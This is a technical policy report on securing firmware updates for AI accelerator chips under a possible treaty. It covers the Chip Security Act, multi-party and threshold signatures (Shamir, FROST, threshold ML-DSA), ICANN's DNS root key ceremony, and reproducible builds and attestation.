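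Transformer rightly points out that timing a signed reply requires neither a back door nor a kill switch. But a firmware update might contain other things, and Chinese customers cannot check because most of the relevant firmware is closed. TRT World's account contains no evidence that a back door exists. Yet even if a complete inspection of today's GPUs found nothing, Nvidia could sign different firmware next month. Reber's warning about single points of failure also applies to Nvidia's own signing key.

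### The Chip Security Act

The United States is close to making some form of chip tracking compulsory. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and House members introduced a matching bill. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill on 26 March 2026 (*Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026).

The Act was not yet law in early December 2026. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, reports that Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on 3 December to include it in the annual defence bill, giving congressional leaders the last approval they needed. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the Act will probably become law, although it still needs the final votes and the White House could press for changes.

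The US House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) would, as The Standard summarises it, make chipmakers track the location of advanced AI processors and notify the government if they suspect that chips have reached prohibited users. The bill's "chip security mechanism" may be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure. The text the House committee passed in March 2026 added examples, including periodic inspections at the customer's site. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who says she has no legal experience, reads these as alternatives the Commerce Department can choose from. Inspections would avoid the problem of who signs the firmware, but she objects that inspecting at predictable intervals would let a smuggler move the evidence beforehand.

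The first version set a deadline of 180 days from enactment, but a June 2026 amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026) allows the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement. If the Act were signed in December 2026, the requirement would take effect by December 2027 at the latest.

If the department chose firmware, US law would in effect decide part of what Nvidia signs. Congress would do so publicly, and for a purpose many governments might accept. But another state that relied on Nvidia's signature would have to consider what later laws, or orders it never heard about, might require of the company.

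### Where more signers would help

Joint approval (several parties holding separate keys) would make pressure from one government harder to hide. If an update for a guarantee processor needed signatures from both American and Chinese approvers, a US order to Nvidia could not by itself put new code on the device. An approver could still refuse to sign a legitimate update, which might leave Nvidia unable to export its chips lawfully. That would be a serious dispute, but all the parties would know about it. The protection disappears if one government can pressure enough of the approvers.

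Requiring several signatures also makes theft harder, because a thief would have to steal several keys. Ideally, the organisations holding them would have different staff and equipment. If they all used the same key-storage product, one flaw in it could expose every key.

Joint approval protects much less against keys unknown to the parties. A manufacturer might leave a test key in its production devices, which would then accept firmware that no approver had seen. OpenTitan's ROM rejects test keys on production devices for this reason. The parties would need a complete list of the keys that each model accepts and would have to check sample devices against it.

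If a mistake in the signature-checking code let an attacker make the device accept an invalid signature, the attacker would not need anyone's key, and five signers would protect the device no better than one. Joint approval may make such mistakes slightly more likely, because the checking code has to handle more keys and rules. Every device of the same design would have the flaw, and the manufacturer might be unable to repair it if it were in read-only memory. The parties' best protection is to examine and test the checking code before they install the first device.

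## Approval by several parties: multiple and threshold signatures

A device can enforce joint approval either by storing a public key for each approver and counting the valid signatures on an update, as FlexHEG does, or by storing one public key whose matching private key the approvers have split among themselves.

### The k-of-n check in flexHEG

A k-of-n rule accepts an update if at least k of n named approvers have signed it. Petrie and Aarne give short pseudocode for such a check in Algorithm 1, which takes the firmware file, a list of signatures labelled with the signers' names, a table of authorised signers with their public keys, and the number k.

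1. Compute the SHA-256 hash of the firmware file.
2. Start an empty set of approvers whose signatures have passed.
3. Go through the signatures one at a time, skipping any whose signer is not in the table or is already in the set.
4. Check the signature against the hash with that approver's public key. If it is valid, add the approver to the set.
5. Accept the update as soon as the set has k members. If the signatures run out before that, reject it.

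Skipping repeated signers stops one approver from meeting the threshold by submitting k signatures. But the code compares names, not keys, so if the table listed the same public key under two names, its owner would count twice. The parties would need to check the table for repeated keys. Other code has to fetch the table and k from storage that the host cannot alter.

The signatures cover only the hash of the file, and the function has no input for a version number, a device model or an expiry date. Suppose three of five approvers sign version 4, discover a serious bug in it and then sign version 5. Their signatures on version 4 remain valid, so a host who wanted to exploit the bug could offer version 4 to the device again, and Algorithm 1 would accept it. The algorithm would also accept a file written for a different model with the same signers.

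Petrie and Aarne leave these checks to other parts of the system. They want the guarantee processor to have rollback protection, which stops a device from returning to older firmware, and they suggest licences that specify a minimum version. The version and model could also go inside the firmware file, like the manifest in an OpenTitan image, so that the signatures cover them. Either way, the device needs more code to read and enforce these details, and reviewers have to examine that code as carefully as the signature check.

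It would be safer for approvers to sign a short statement giving the update's hash, version, device model, expiry date and purpose. If they sign only the hash, a signature made for a laboratory test also approves the update for every device in the field. Approvers also cannot withdraw a signature, so if one signs a version that the others reject, that signature still counts if the others change their minds a year later.

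### How many approvers can forge or block an update

Under a k-of-n rule, k approvers who collude, or a thief who steals k approvers' keys, can install any firmware on the devices. Blocking an update takes at least n − k + 1 refusals, which leave only k − 1 approvers to sign it.

| Rule | Approvers needed to forge an update | Approvers needed to block an update |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
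| 4 of 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 |

The two numbers always add up to n + 1, so for a fixed number of approvers, raising the number needed to forge an update by one lowers the number needed to block it by one. Suppose that each approver has a 5% chance of being unable or unwilling to sign a particular update, independently of the others. A 3-of-5 update then fails about 0.1% of the time, a 4-of-5 update about 2% and a 5-of-5 update about 23%. Real approvers are not independent, because two of them may answer to the same government.

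*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* says that when new rules need k of n votes, a state needs n − k votes to block them on its own, but the correct number is n − k + 1. If a rule required 67 of 100 votes, a state with 33 could refuse and the other 67 would still pass the update, so a state would need 34 to block it. Under a 5-of-5 rule, n − k is zero, which would mean that a state with no votes could block. The paper's own example, in which two of three approvers must collude to hold the system hostage under a majority rule, fits the correct formula. A state that used n − k to negotiate its share of votes would have no veto.

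A forgery can also be permanent, because k dishonest approvers could use one update to remove everyone else from the list of signers. A higher threshold for changes to the list would help, but only if the code that enforces it is equally hard to change.

### Splitting one private key

An alternative to counting signatures is for the approvers to share a single private key. The usual method is Shamir secret sharing, which Adi Shamir published in 1979. It relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line, while a line through one point can have any slope.

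For a 2-of-3 example, take the private key to be 11 and do all arithmetic modulo 17, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 17. Someone picks a random slope, say 5, and draws the line

f(x) = 11 + 5x (mod 17)

The key is the line's value at x = 0. Each approver receives the value at a different point, so approver 1 gets f(1) = 16, approver 2 gets f(2) = 4 and approver 3 gets f(3) = 9.

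Any two approvers can recover the key. Approvers 1 and 3 multiply their shares by 10 and 8, fixed weights that depend only on which approvers take part, and add the results:

10 × 16 + 8 × 9 = 232 = 11 (mod 17)

Approver 1 alone learns nothing about the key, because each possible key from 0 to 16 has exactly one slope that gives a share of 16. A 3-of-5 rule uses a parabola instead of a line, because three points determine a parabola. Higher thresholds use curves of higher degree. Real keys are numbers of about 256 bits.

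In this simple version, whoever drew the line knows the key, and so do the approvers who recover it to sign an update. Distributed key generation removes the first weakness, and a threshold signature protocol removes the second.

### Creating the key without a dealer

In distributed key generation, each approver chooses its own line. The shared key is the sum of their secrets, but nobody ever calculates that sum. In the example, let the public key for a private key s be 8ˢ modulo 103. Powers of 8 modulo 103 repeat every 17 steps, which is why the private arithmetic works modulo 17. With numbers of realistic size, nobody knows a practical way to recover s from the public key.

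1. The approvers secretly choose the lines 4 + x, 2 + x and 5 + 3x.
2. Each publishes a commitment to both numbers in its line, in the form of powers of 8. Approver 1 publishes 8⁴ = 79 and 8¹ = 8. Each also proves that it knows the secret behind its commitment, so that nobody can choose a contribution designed to cancel the others' contributions.
3. Each privately sends every other approver the height of its line at that approver's number. Approver 1 sends approver 2 the value 4 + 2 = 6.
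4. The recipients check what they receive against the commitments. Approver 2 calculates 8⁶ and 79 × 8², finds that both equal 9, and accepts the value. If they differed, it would complain publicly.
5. Each approver adds up the values for its own number, including the one from its own line. Approver 1 gets 5 + 3 + 8 = 16, approver 2 gets 4 and approver 3 gets 9.

The shares are the same as before, and they add up to the private key, 4 + 2 + 5 = 11. Anyone can multiply the published values 79, 64 and 14 modulo 103 to get the public key, 23, which is 8¹¹ modulo 103.

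For a treaty, having the approvers generate the key jointly is a large improvement on having a manufacturer or an international agency create it and hand out shares, because the parties could never prove that the manufacturer or agency had deleted its copy. When the rule is n of n, one honest approver is enough to keep the complete key from the others. Under a lower threshold k, the key is safe as long as fewer than k approvers pool their shares.

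### Signing with FROST

FROST lets k approvers sign with a shared key without reassembling it. Chelsea Komlo and Ian Goldberg designed it in 2020, and the Internet Research Task Force published a specification, RFC 9591, in 2024. FROST produces Schnorr signatures, a type of elliptic-curve signature, and a verifier cannot tell them from signatures made with one ordinary key. RFC 9591 does not cover distributed key generation, so the approvers would have to agree on a protocol for it separately.

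FROST takes two rounds. A coordinator passes messages between the signers but needs no share of the key.

In the first round, each signer picks two random secret numbers, called nonces, and sends the coordinator the public version of each. Signers can do this before anyone knows which update they will sign.

**Round two.** The coordinator sends every signer the proposed message and the complete list of public nonces. Each signer reviews the message and hashes it together with the list. It uses the result to blend its two nonces into one, r. Everyone can calculate R, the public version of all the blended nonces together, and then a challenge c, which is a hash of R, the public key and the message. A signer with share s and weight w returns

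z = r + c × w × s

The coordinator adds up these replies. The signature is R together with the total.

Suppose that approvers 1 and 3 sign, their blended nonces are 3 and 7, and the challenge is 6. Modulo 17, approver 1 returns 3 + 6 × 10 × 16 = 11 and approver 3 returns 7 + 6 × 8 × 9 = 14. These add up to 25, which is 8 modulo 17. A verifier calculates 8⁸ = 61 modulo 103 and compares it with R × 23⁶, where R = 8¹⁰ = 93. That product is also 61, so the signature is valid. The approvers produced it without anyone calculating the private key, 11.

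The two nonces prevent a known attack on simpler designs. If each signer used a single nonce, a dishonest participant could run many signing sessions at once and combine the honest signers' replies into a signature on a message nobody had approved. Blending the two nonces ties each reply to one message and one set of signers.

A signer must also never use the same nonces twice, because anyone who saw both replies could work out its share of the key. Accidental reuse can happen if an approver restores its signing computer from a backup. The coordinator can check each reply and identify a signer that sent a bad one, but the approvers then have to start again.

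### Separate signatures or one threshold signature

The two approaches compare as follows for a 3-of-5 rule. Ed25519 is a common elliptic-curve signature that FROST can produce, and ML-DSA-44 is the smallest version of the quantum-resistant ML-DSA.

| | Separate signatures | One threshold signature |
|---|---|---|
| Public keys on the device, Ed25519 | 160 bytes | 32 bytes |
| Signatures with each update, Ed25519 | 192 bytes | 64 bytes |
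| Public keys on the device, ML-DSA-44 | 6,560 bytes | 1,312 bytes |
| Signatures with each update, ML-DSA-44 | 7,260 bytes | 2,420 bytes |
| Evidence of who signed | In the signatures | None in the signature |
| Replacing one approver | New signer list on every device | New shares, same public key |
| Code on the device | Signature check, signer table and counting | Signature check only |

The added size of multiple signatures hardly matters when the firmware is megabytes long. Space for the public keys is scarcer, since the chip may need to keep them in one-time-programmable memory, but it could store a 32-byte hash of each key there and read the full key from the update.

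A more important difference between multiple and threshold signatures is accountability. If three of five approvers separately sign a malicious update, their signatures are evidence against them, although any of them can claim that its key was stolen. A threshold signature looks the same whichever three approvers made it, so all five can deny involvement. *Introducing Pebble* (Lapiha, 2026) describes an extension to a commercial ML-DSA protocol that ties the signers' identities to the signature without changing its format. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, and the treaty's devices or inspectors would still have to check the extra information. Proving innocence is harder under either approach. Petrie and Aarne point out that an approver would need hardware-backed evidence from every device containing its private key to show that it had not signed an update.

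Replacing approvers' keys is easier with a threshold signature, because the approvers can issue new shares of the same key without updating the devices. But k approvers could also issue shares to a new group without telling the rest, and no device would show any change. Old shares can also still be combined to sign, so a departing approver must delete its share, and the others cannot confirm that it did. With separate signatures, removing an approver requires a device update that everybody can see.

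The strongest argument for threshold signatures is that they keep the device simple, which lowers the risk of bugs in the signature-checking code. Threshold signatures could also work with existing chips if the chips' makers put the shared public key on them. The choice of protocol depends on which signatures the chip checks. OpenTitan's ROM, for instance, checks ECDSA signatures, which FROST does not produce but other threshold protocols do.

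Separate signatures also require less coordination among the approvers. Each can review an update in its own time, on an offline computer, with its own equipment and even its own signature algorithm. Threshold signers must exchange messages in a shared protocol, and a flaw in that protocol could expose the single key on which all approvals depend. Separate signatures make it simple to set different thresholds for different kinds of update, because the device only has to compare the number of signatures with a different k. A threshold scheme would need another shared key for each value of k.

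For a few states that distrust each other, separate signatures are probably the better choice, at least on new hardware. Each state could still use a threshold signature internally by splitting its key among several agencies, and the devices would verify it as one ordinary signature from that state.

### Hash-based signatures with several signers

Neither Ed25519 nor FROST would be safe against a large quantum computer. Approvers who sign separately can each switch to an existing quantum-resistant algorithm, but sharing one quantum-resistant key among several approvers is much harder.

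LMS and XMSS, the hash-based schemes that require the signer to keep a record, have public keys of only 32 to 64 bytes and signatures of 2,500 to 12,000 bytes, according to D'Onghia and Lioy. Each private key is a large collection of one-time keys, and the signer needs the record to avoid reusing one. A one-time key is a set of secret values. To sign a message, the signer hashes each value the number of times given by the corresponding digit of the message and publishes the results. Anyone can hash a published value further, but nobody can reverse the hashing. The signer also signs a checksum that falls whenever a digit rises, so a forger who raised a digit would have to lower the checksum, which would require reversing a hash.

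Signing two different messages with the same one-time key breaks this protection. The second signature reveals other points on the same chains, and a forger may be able to combine the earlier revealed point from each chain into a signature on a third message.

An approver with its own LMS key needs to track only the one-time keys it has used itself, but approvers that share an LMS key must all agree on which one-time keys they have used. Any two groups of k out of n approvers have at least 2k − n members in common. Under a 3-of-5 rule, at least one approver is in both groups and could notice that a one-time key had already been used, if it is honest and its record is up to date. Under a 2-of-4 rule, two separate pairs could use the same one-time key without either pair knowing.

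The approvers could instead divide the one-time keys in advance among all possible signing groups. A small LMS key has 1,024 one-time keys, and five approvers can form ten groups of three, so each group would get 102. Approvers sign firmware rarely enough for this to work. At one update a month, even one group's share would last more than eight years.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) guards against the reuse of one-time keys even when there is only one signer. Its 2020 rules for LMS and XMSS, Special Publication 800-208, require the signer to create and use the keys in hardware that never exports them, which also rules out ordinary backups. To limit the damage if hardware is lost, a signer can give each of several modules its own set of one-time keys and use a top-level key to sign each module's public key.

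SLH-DSA needs no record of used one-time keys, so it suits approvers who sign separately, although three of its signatures would take at least 23,568 bytes. To share an SLH-DSA key securely, the approvers would have to jointly compute a very large number of hashes on secret inputs. The first OpenTitan chips pair SLH-DSA with an elliptic-curve signature, and approvers could share the elliptic-curve key fairly easily, but not the SLH-DSA key.

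### Threshold ML-DSA

ML-DSA signing is hard to split among several approvers for a different reason. A signer produces a candidate signature, checks whether it would reveal information about the private key, and if so discards it and tries again. Several approvers therefore have to decide together whether to discard a candidate without showing it to one another.

*Efficient Threshold ML-DSA*, by Celi, del Pino and colleagues, offers one solution. The private key is a sum of small pieces, and in a k-of-n scheme each piece goes to a different group of n − k + 1 approvers, the smallest number that can block an update. In a 2-of-3 scheme, each approver holds a different two of the three pieces, so any two approvers together have all of them. To sign, each participant uses some of its pieces to make a partial signature, and reveals it only after checking that it is safe to publish. The participants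 then add the partial signatures and check that the result is small enough for the ML-DSA format.

The protocol takes three rounds and produces a signature that any standard ML-DSA verifier accepts. Celi and colleagues report how much traffic each participant generates per attempt for ML-DSA-44. They chose settings intended to make each attempt succeed about half the time, so a signature takes about two attempts on average.

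| Rule | Pieces of the key | Approvers holding each piece | Traffic per participant per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 3 | 2 | 15.8 kB |
| 3 of 5 | 10 | 3 | 73.5 kB |
| 4 of 5 | 10 | 2 | 157.4 kB |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 | 84.0 kB |

A 5-of-5 scheme is more efficient than a 4-of-5 scheme because each participant uses only one piece, which keeps its partial signature small and makes rejection less likely. In the team's tests, one signing attempt by four of six participants in Taipei, Virginia and London took about 0.75 seconds, which is negligible compared with the days or weeks that approvers would spend reviewing the code.

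The number of approvers is a tighter limit. The team designed the scheme for up to six and estimates that eight could need as much as 70 MB per participant per attempt. An agreement with more approvers than that would need separate signatures, another protocol, or blocs of states that each act as one approver.

Celi and colleagues also show how to split an existing ML-DSA key, at a loss of roughly 7 to 12 bits of security. Losing 12 bits would reduce the work needed for an attack by a factor of about 4,000, but the attack would still be impractical. A treaty party would worry far more about the manufacturer's old copy of the unsplit key. Using the protocol's distributed key generation instead avoids both problems.

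Silence Laboratories' *Pebble*, which describes a competing protocol, says that the security proof of Celi and colleagues' scheme relies on assumptions and heuristics. Silence Laboratories has an interest in saying so, but Celi and colleagues acknowledge using a heuristic bound to choose their settings and a heuristic estimate of the overhead of splitting an existing key.

*TALUS* (Kao and Chang, 2026) reduces signing to one or two online rounds for any number of approvers. It caps each key at about 16,000 signatures because each signature leaks a little information, but firmware approvers could sign daily for more than 40 years before reaching the cap. The one-round version relies on a trusted enclave, a protected area of a processor, which brings back the problem of finding hardware that every party trusts. The two-round version requires n to be at least 2k − 1, which permits 2 of 3 and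 3 of 5 but rules out 4 of 5 and 5 of 5. It also uses a committee of 2k − 1 members, so a 3-of-5 scheme seems to need all five approvers present, and one absentee could hold up an update that only three had to approve.

None of these protocols is a NIST standard yet. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) opened the call for proposals in January. NIST wants threshold schemes to produce outputs interchangeable with those of the ordinary algorithm, so a device that already checks ML-DSA signatures would not need new checking code. By 20 November 2026, NIST had listed 60 preliminary write-ups, including FROST, TALUS, a hash-based scheme called Haystack, and Mithril, which del Pino, Celi and colleagues (2026) presented at a NIST workshop.

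A listing is not an endorsement. Brandao (2026), in *Threshold Call, Previews, Workshop*, expected full submissions in October, but in late November NIST had still not confirmed the deadlines. Public analysis will follow the submissions, so treaty negotiators who wanted a standardised threshold ML-DSA would have to wait, probably for years, whereas separate ML-DSA signatures are available now.

### The key ceremony for the internet's root

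Whichever signature scheme they choose, approvers must create and use their keys in a way that others can trust. The best-known public example is the root key of the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names such as example.org into network addresses. Software around the world relies on this key to check signed DNS records. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a non-profit based in California, has managed it since 2010. The key does not protect AI hardware, but ICANN has to convince people in many countries that no single person can misuse it.

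ICANN keeps the private key in hardware security modules, tamper-resistant computers that can sign with a key but are designed never to reveal it. The modules are at two guarded sites, in Virginia and California. Each site has seven volunteers from the internet community, called crypto officers, who hold keys to safe-deposit boxes containing smart cards. At least three of the seven must take part for a module to sign. Another seven volunteers hold parts of the key that unlocks the backup, and restoring it would take five of them.

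The ceremonies happen four times a year. Staff follow a published script, an outside auditor attends and ICANN streams the event online. In a normal ceremony, the participants sign about three months' worth of the keys used for day-to-day signing.

Physical failure and absent signers have both disrupted these arrangements. In February 2020 staff could not open a safe in California, which delayed the ceremony by several days. Two months later the pandemic stopped most officers from travelling. Some sent their safe-deposit keys to ICANN's staff and followed the ceremony remotely. The participants signed nine months of material at once to avoid meeting again soon. The officers could hand over their keys because they trusted ICANN. Rival states probably would not hand over theirs, so they would want a procedure for absent approvers in place beforehand.

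Replacing the root key was slower. ICANN planned to do it in October 2017, then postponed it for a year because data suggested that some operators' systems were not ready for the new key. It scheduled the following replacement for October 2026, more than two years after creating the next key. Firmware approvers who used separate signatures would face the same delay whenever they replaced a key, because every device must receive the new key before the old one is retired.

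Unlike a threshold signature, the ceremony uses hardware modules that each contain the whole key. The three-officer rule is a setting in the module, so the officers depend on the manufacturer to have implemented it correctly. States could copy the published scripts, the auditors and the cameras, but should not put a complete key in a machine that one of them built. With separate signatures, each state would hold a ceremony for its own key on equipment it had chosen, and would not need to trust anyone else's module.

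## Reproducible builds and what prevents them

Even a perfect key ceremony gives no evidence about the build, in which a compiler and other tools turn the source code that approvers read into the binary they sign. If someone had tampered with the manufacturer's build server, five honest approvers could review clean source and then put valid signatures on an altered binary.

Attackers have inserted malicious code into ordinary software during the build, where reviewers reading the source would not find it. *Reproducible Builds* (Lamb and Zacchiroli, 2021) describes one such attack, on the network management product SolarWinds Orion. The attack was discovered in December 2020 and led to a serious data breach across several branches of the US government.

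### Building and comparing

The remedy is for each approver to build the firmware itself and compare the result with everyone else's. This works only if the build is reproducible. The approvers would take these steps:

1. The approvers agree on the exact source, the build instructions, and the version and hash of every tool and library.
2. Each approver reviews the source and builds it on machines that it controls.
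3. Each removes any signatures from its file and hashes the rest. It joins this hash to a secret random number and sends the others only a hash of the combination.
4. When everyone has done so, the approvers reveal their results and random numbers.
5. An approver signs only if its result matches the others' and the file that the manufacturer intends to distribute.

Open-source projects do not normally use the secret random numbers. In a treaty, the numbers would stop an understaffed approver from copying another approver's result and claiming to have done the work.

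Lamb and Zacchiroli suggest that when builders get different results, users might trust the one that more than half of the builders report. That suits a large community of volunteers, but three allied states out of five could outvote the one approver that had noticed an altered file. Under a treaty, a mismatch should hold up the update until somebody explains it. An approver could abuse this by inventing a mismatch, so the parties could require anyone who reports one to hand over its file and a full record of its build.

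Debian, a large free operating system, already keeps such records. Each package (a program or library that users install as a unit) comes with a file listing the exact versions of everything used to build it and the hashes of the results. A builder can use the list to recreate the environment and repeat the build. For Nix, another large collection of software, *Lila* (Malka and Engelen, 2026) describes a tool that collects signed results from independent builders in one database. The tool still relies on a central server, so treaty parties would want to keep their own copies of the database.

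The equipment for independently checking builds is cheap. *Reproducible Builds and Insights from an Independent Verifier for Arch Linux* (Drexel, Hänggi and Méndez Veiga, 2025) describes a checker for Arch Linux, a free operating system, that ran on a refurbished PC with 16 GB of memory, although building the largest packages takes at least 32 GB. A state could easily afford this for a single firmware image, and would spend far more on reading the source code.

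When the hashes match, the inspecting party also has its own reference value for measured boot. But if every approver used the same compromised compiler, they would all get the same compromised file, and preventing that requires separate measures.

### Why the same source gives different files

Without special care, two builds of the same source usually differ in small ways that don't affect what the program does. Comparing hashes doesn't show whether a difference is harmless or malicious, so engineers have to remove every difference.

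| Cause | How it changes the file | Standard fix |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamps | Tools write the current date into the file | Leave dates out, or set SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH, a variable that gives every tool the same date, usually that of the last change to the source |
| File order | The operating system lists the files in a folder in no fixed order, and the build joins them in that order | Sort the list |
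| Build paths | The compiler records the name of the folder it worked in | Use compiler options that shorten the path, or the same folder everywhere |
| Parallel compilation | Tasks running at the same time finish in a different order | Sort the results before writing them |
| Randomness | Tools generate random identifiers or process lists in random order | Fix the starting value of the random generator, or sort |
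| Archive metadata | Archives store each file's owner and modification time | Set a fixed owner and time |
| Uninitialised memory | Unused gaps in the file contain whatever was in memory before | Fill the gaps with zeros |
| Unpinned tools | A newer compiler or library produces different code | Fix the exact version and hash of each one |

Timestamps are the most common cause of unreproducible builds. Drexel and colleagues counted 422 documented problems as of November 2023 and attributed 30% to timestamps, 17% to randomness and 16% to paths. Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2025), in *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?*, attributed only about 15% of the failures in Nix to embedded dates. Nix's standard build process already sets SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH. Most fixes for these problems take a line or two of code.

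Finding the cause of a difference takes much longer than detecting it. The main tool is diffoscope, which unpacks two files layer by layer and shows where they differ in human-readable form. It can't always show why they differ. For example, some Debian packages differ only in an identifier calculated partly from debugging information, which the build then moves to a separate package. Gevers acknowledges in *Re* (2026), a message to Debian's developers, that the automatic comparison does not currently cover those separate packages, so it shows the changed identifier but not the difference that caused it. Approvers should therefore keep their intermediate files as well as the final image.

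### Signatures and secrets inside the file

Firmware files often contain their own signatures, as OpenTitan's images do in their manifests. An approver without the private key cannot reproduce the signature. Even the signer may get a different signature each time, because many signature algorithms use a fresh random number. The approvers therefore have to compare the files without the signatures.

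The parties need a precise rule for excluding signatures from the comparison. If the comparison tool skipped a loosely defined region of the file, an attacker could put code or data there that no comparison would cover. The parties should specify the position and length of each signature, and check that those bytes contain a valid signature and nothing else. A simpler solution is to deliver the signatures separately. Petrie and Aarne's k-of-n check already takes them as a separate list, so approvers using it would have no signatures to strip out.

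A certificate or secret key inside the code that the device measures is a bigger problem, because it changes the measurement too. The usual fix is to leave secrets out of the build and send them to the device after it has proved what code it is running.

### Rates in large software collections

In 2021 Lamb and Zacchiroli reported that developers could reproducibly build over 95% of the more than 30,000 packages in Debian's development branch. That figure came from a stress test, which builds each package twice in environments that differ as much as possible. For the second build, the testers set the clock 18 months ahead, change the computer's name, language and operating system kernel, and reverse the order of files. The Reproducible Builds project, which Lamb helps to run, now reports 95.4% on the same kind of test for Debian's next release, forky, on ordinary PC processors. The rate has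 hardly changed since 2021, but the number of packages has grown to about 38,000.

Debian now has a second, more practical test, which recreates the recorded build environment for each package Debian distributes and tries to produce the same file. Gevers says some people call this the "easy" test, but that it is the one that matters to users. It is also closer to what treaty approvers would do. They would still benefit from a stress test, because it reveals hidden dependence on one machine before that machine breaks or an urgent patch arrives.

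The table gives the latest results. Levsen (2026), in *reproduce.debian.net*, presented the Debian figures on 9 May 2026.

| Collection | Reproducible | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Debian forky, packages for PC processors | 97.2% | May 2026 |
| Debian forky, packages that work on any processor | 98.3% | May 2026 |
| Debian trixie (current release), packages for PC processors | 95.6% | May 2026 |
| Security updates for trixie, packages for PC processors | 82.7% | May 2026 |
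| Arch Linux | 86.3% | Undated |
| Nix | 69% to 91%, generally rising | Software from 2017 to 2023 |

The figure from Arch Linux's *Reproducible status* compares with 75.8% in November 2023. Arch's small "core" collection of essential packages is 95.5% reproducible. The Nix figures come from Malka and colleagues, who rebuilt 709,816 packages from 17 snapshots of the collection. More than 99% could still be built. But they downloaded each package's tools and source from Nix's official store instead of rebuilding them, so the experiment did not test whether the store's tools were genuine.

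Debian's low reproducibility rate for security updates should worry treaty planners, because approvers would have the least time to investigate urgent patches. The sample is small, with only 15 failing source packages, and Levsen's figures do not show whether haste caused the failures.

Even when 97% of components match, a whole device image can be unlikely to, because one mismatched component changes the hash of the image. If each component independently had a 97.2% chance of matching, an image with 100 components would match about 6% of the time, and one with 20 components about 57% of the time. Treaty engineers should do much better, since they would choose their components and fix the failures, but they would still have reason to use few components.

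Debian improved partly by changing its rules. In *bits from the release team*, Gevers (2026) announced that on 9 May Debian's software had begun blocking new packages that could not be reproduced from entering the next release, along with existing packages that had stopped being reproducible. Maintainers can ask for exceptions. Levsen told Debian's developers that reaching 100% reproducibility is a political decision, not a technical one. Approvers could agree to a stricter version of this rule and sign only releases they have reproduced.

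### Software that depends on attestation

Reproducibility matters more for software that runs in trusted execution environments (TEEs) than for most of Debian. A TEE is a protected area of a processor that can attest to the code inside it. Intel's SGX protects a single program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine. A user who receives a measurement of the code in a TEE needs to know which source code it corresponds to, just as an inspecting party would with a guarantee processor.

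Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues (2026), in *They don't care about this*, tested how often users can find out. They began with 232 projects from a public list of open-source SGX software and 35 products from the Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud marketplaces. They kept projects that were still active and either ran in a TEE or contributed code to one, and excluded products that customers could not buy directly, which left 115.

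The team could not take the test further for 88 of the 115, because 59 had published source but no reference measurement or finished binary to compare a build with, seven had a reference but no source, and 22 had neither. The team tried to build the latest release of each of the other 27 from the public instructions, and 25 compiled. They extracted the measurement from each build, and seven were correct. The team reproduced three more after the developers supplied missing information. In total, ten of the 115 (8.7%) were reproducible.

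The team learned the cause of failure for nine of the 20 projects that did not match at first.

- Microsoft's Confidential Consortium Framework, a system for running shared applications, matched once the team used the same folder name as Microsoft's build server.
- Gramine, which runs ordinary Linux programs inside SGX, matched only when the team switched from the Ubuntu system in the instructions to the developers' actual Debian system, with the same libraries and settings.
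- Marblerun needed build settings that its developers had not published.
- Two projects relied on components that were no longer available, and a third on components that even its developers could not fully identify.
- Versions of the NGINX web server and the MongoDB database generated a new certificate during each build, which changed the measurement every time.
- Secret Network, a blockchain that promises private contracts, had an undisclosed signing key in its SGX build. Users could read its source, but could not confirm that the published program came from it.

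The remaining developers did not reply. The team investigated two of their projects and ruled out several causes, but reproduced neither. In one, Mystikos, the folder name and the file system type both affected the result, but correcting the folder name did not produce a match.

Microsoft's framework and Secret Network have improved in newer versions, and both now publish instructions for SEV-SNP that worked without help. But for Secret Network's TDX version, only two of the five measurements matched, and the developers had not explained the difference when Wilde and colleagues wrote up the study.

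Build tools seemed to matter. Among non-academic projects, three of the seven that used Bazel, Nix or Yocto were reproducible, compared with three of the 57 projects with no identified build system. Bazel, Nix and Yocto make developers specify exactly what goes into the build. Teams that choose such strict tools probably also care more about reproducibility, so the tools may not explain the whole difference.

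Wilde and colleagues then interviewed 12 developers of SGX software. Only one described reproducibility as a priority, and that developer's team refused to release a version without it. Eight said it had little or no priority. Seven misunderstood "reproducible" to mean that other people could repeat the program's results. One developer said that companies "know this is a problem, but they don't care about this". The developer who prioritized it said that customers lost interest when they learned what checking a build involved, and that for some it was enough to tick a box.

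Reproducibility did not seem especially expensive. One developer said an employee had spent five or six weeks on it, and another estimated that it took 5% to 10% of the development budget over the years. The interviews are weaker evidence than the builds, because half of the interviewees were academics, who often write prototypes, and only a small share of those invited agreed to talk. Still, the findings are consistent. The main obstacle in Wilde and colleagues' sample was that nobody with authority required the builds to match. A treaty could require this, but it would also have to secure access to the source code.

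### Firmware for chips and devices

Firmware adds obstacles that are rare in open-source software. Many manufacturers include prebuilt binary components from suppliers, for example to set up memory or run a network connection. The build copies these components into the image, so every approver can get the same hash even if a large part of the image comes from source code that none of them has read. Approvers should publish a list of these components with each release, and the parties could demand the source or keep the components on a separate processor that cannot reach the guarantee processor's memory.

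Some manufacturers also use commercial compilers. Each approver would need a licence for the same version, perhaps years after the vendor had stopped selling it, and export controls might prevent some states from buying it. Treaty designers can avoid both problems by requiring an open-source compiler from the start.

Data that belongs to a single device, such as a serial number or calibration settings, should stay outside the firmware image. If the factory builds it in, every device has its own hash, and the inspecting party needs thousands of reference values. OpenTitan's device-specific signatures work better because approvers can compare one common image and calculate each device's signed hash from it.

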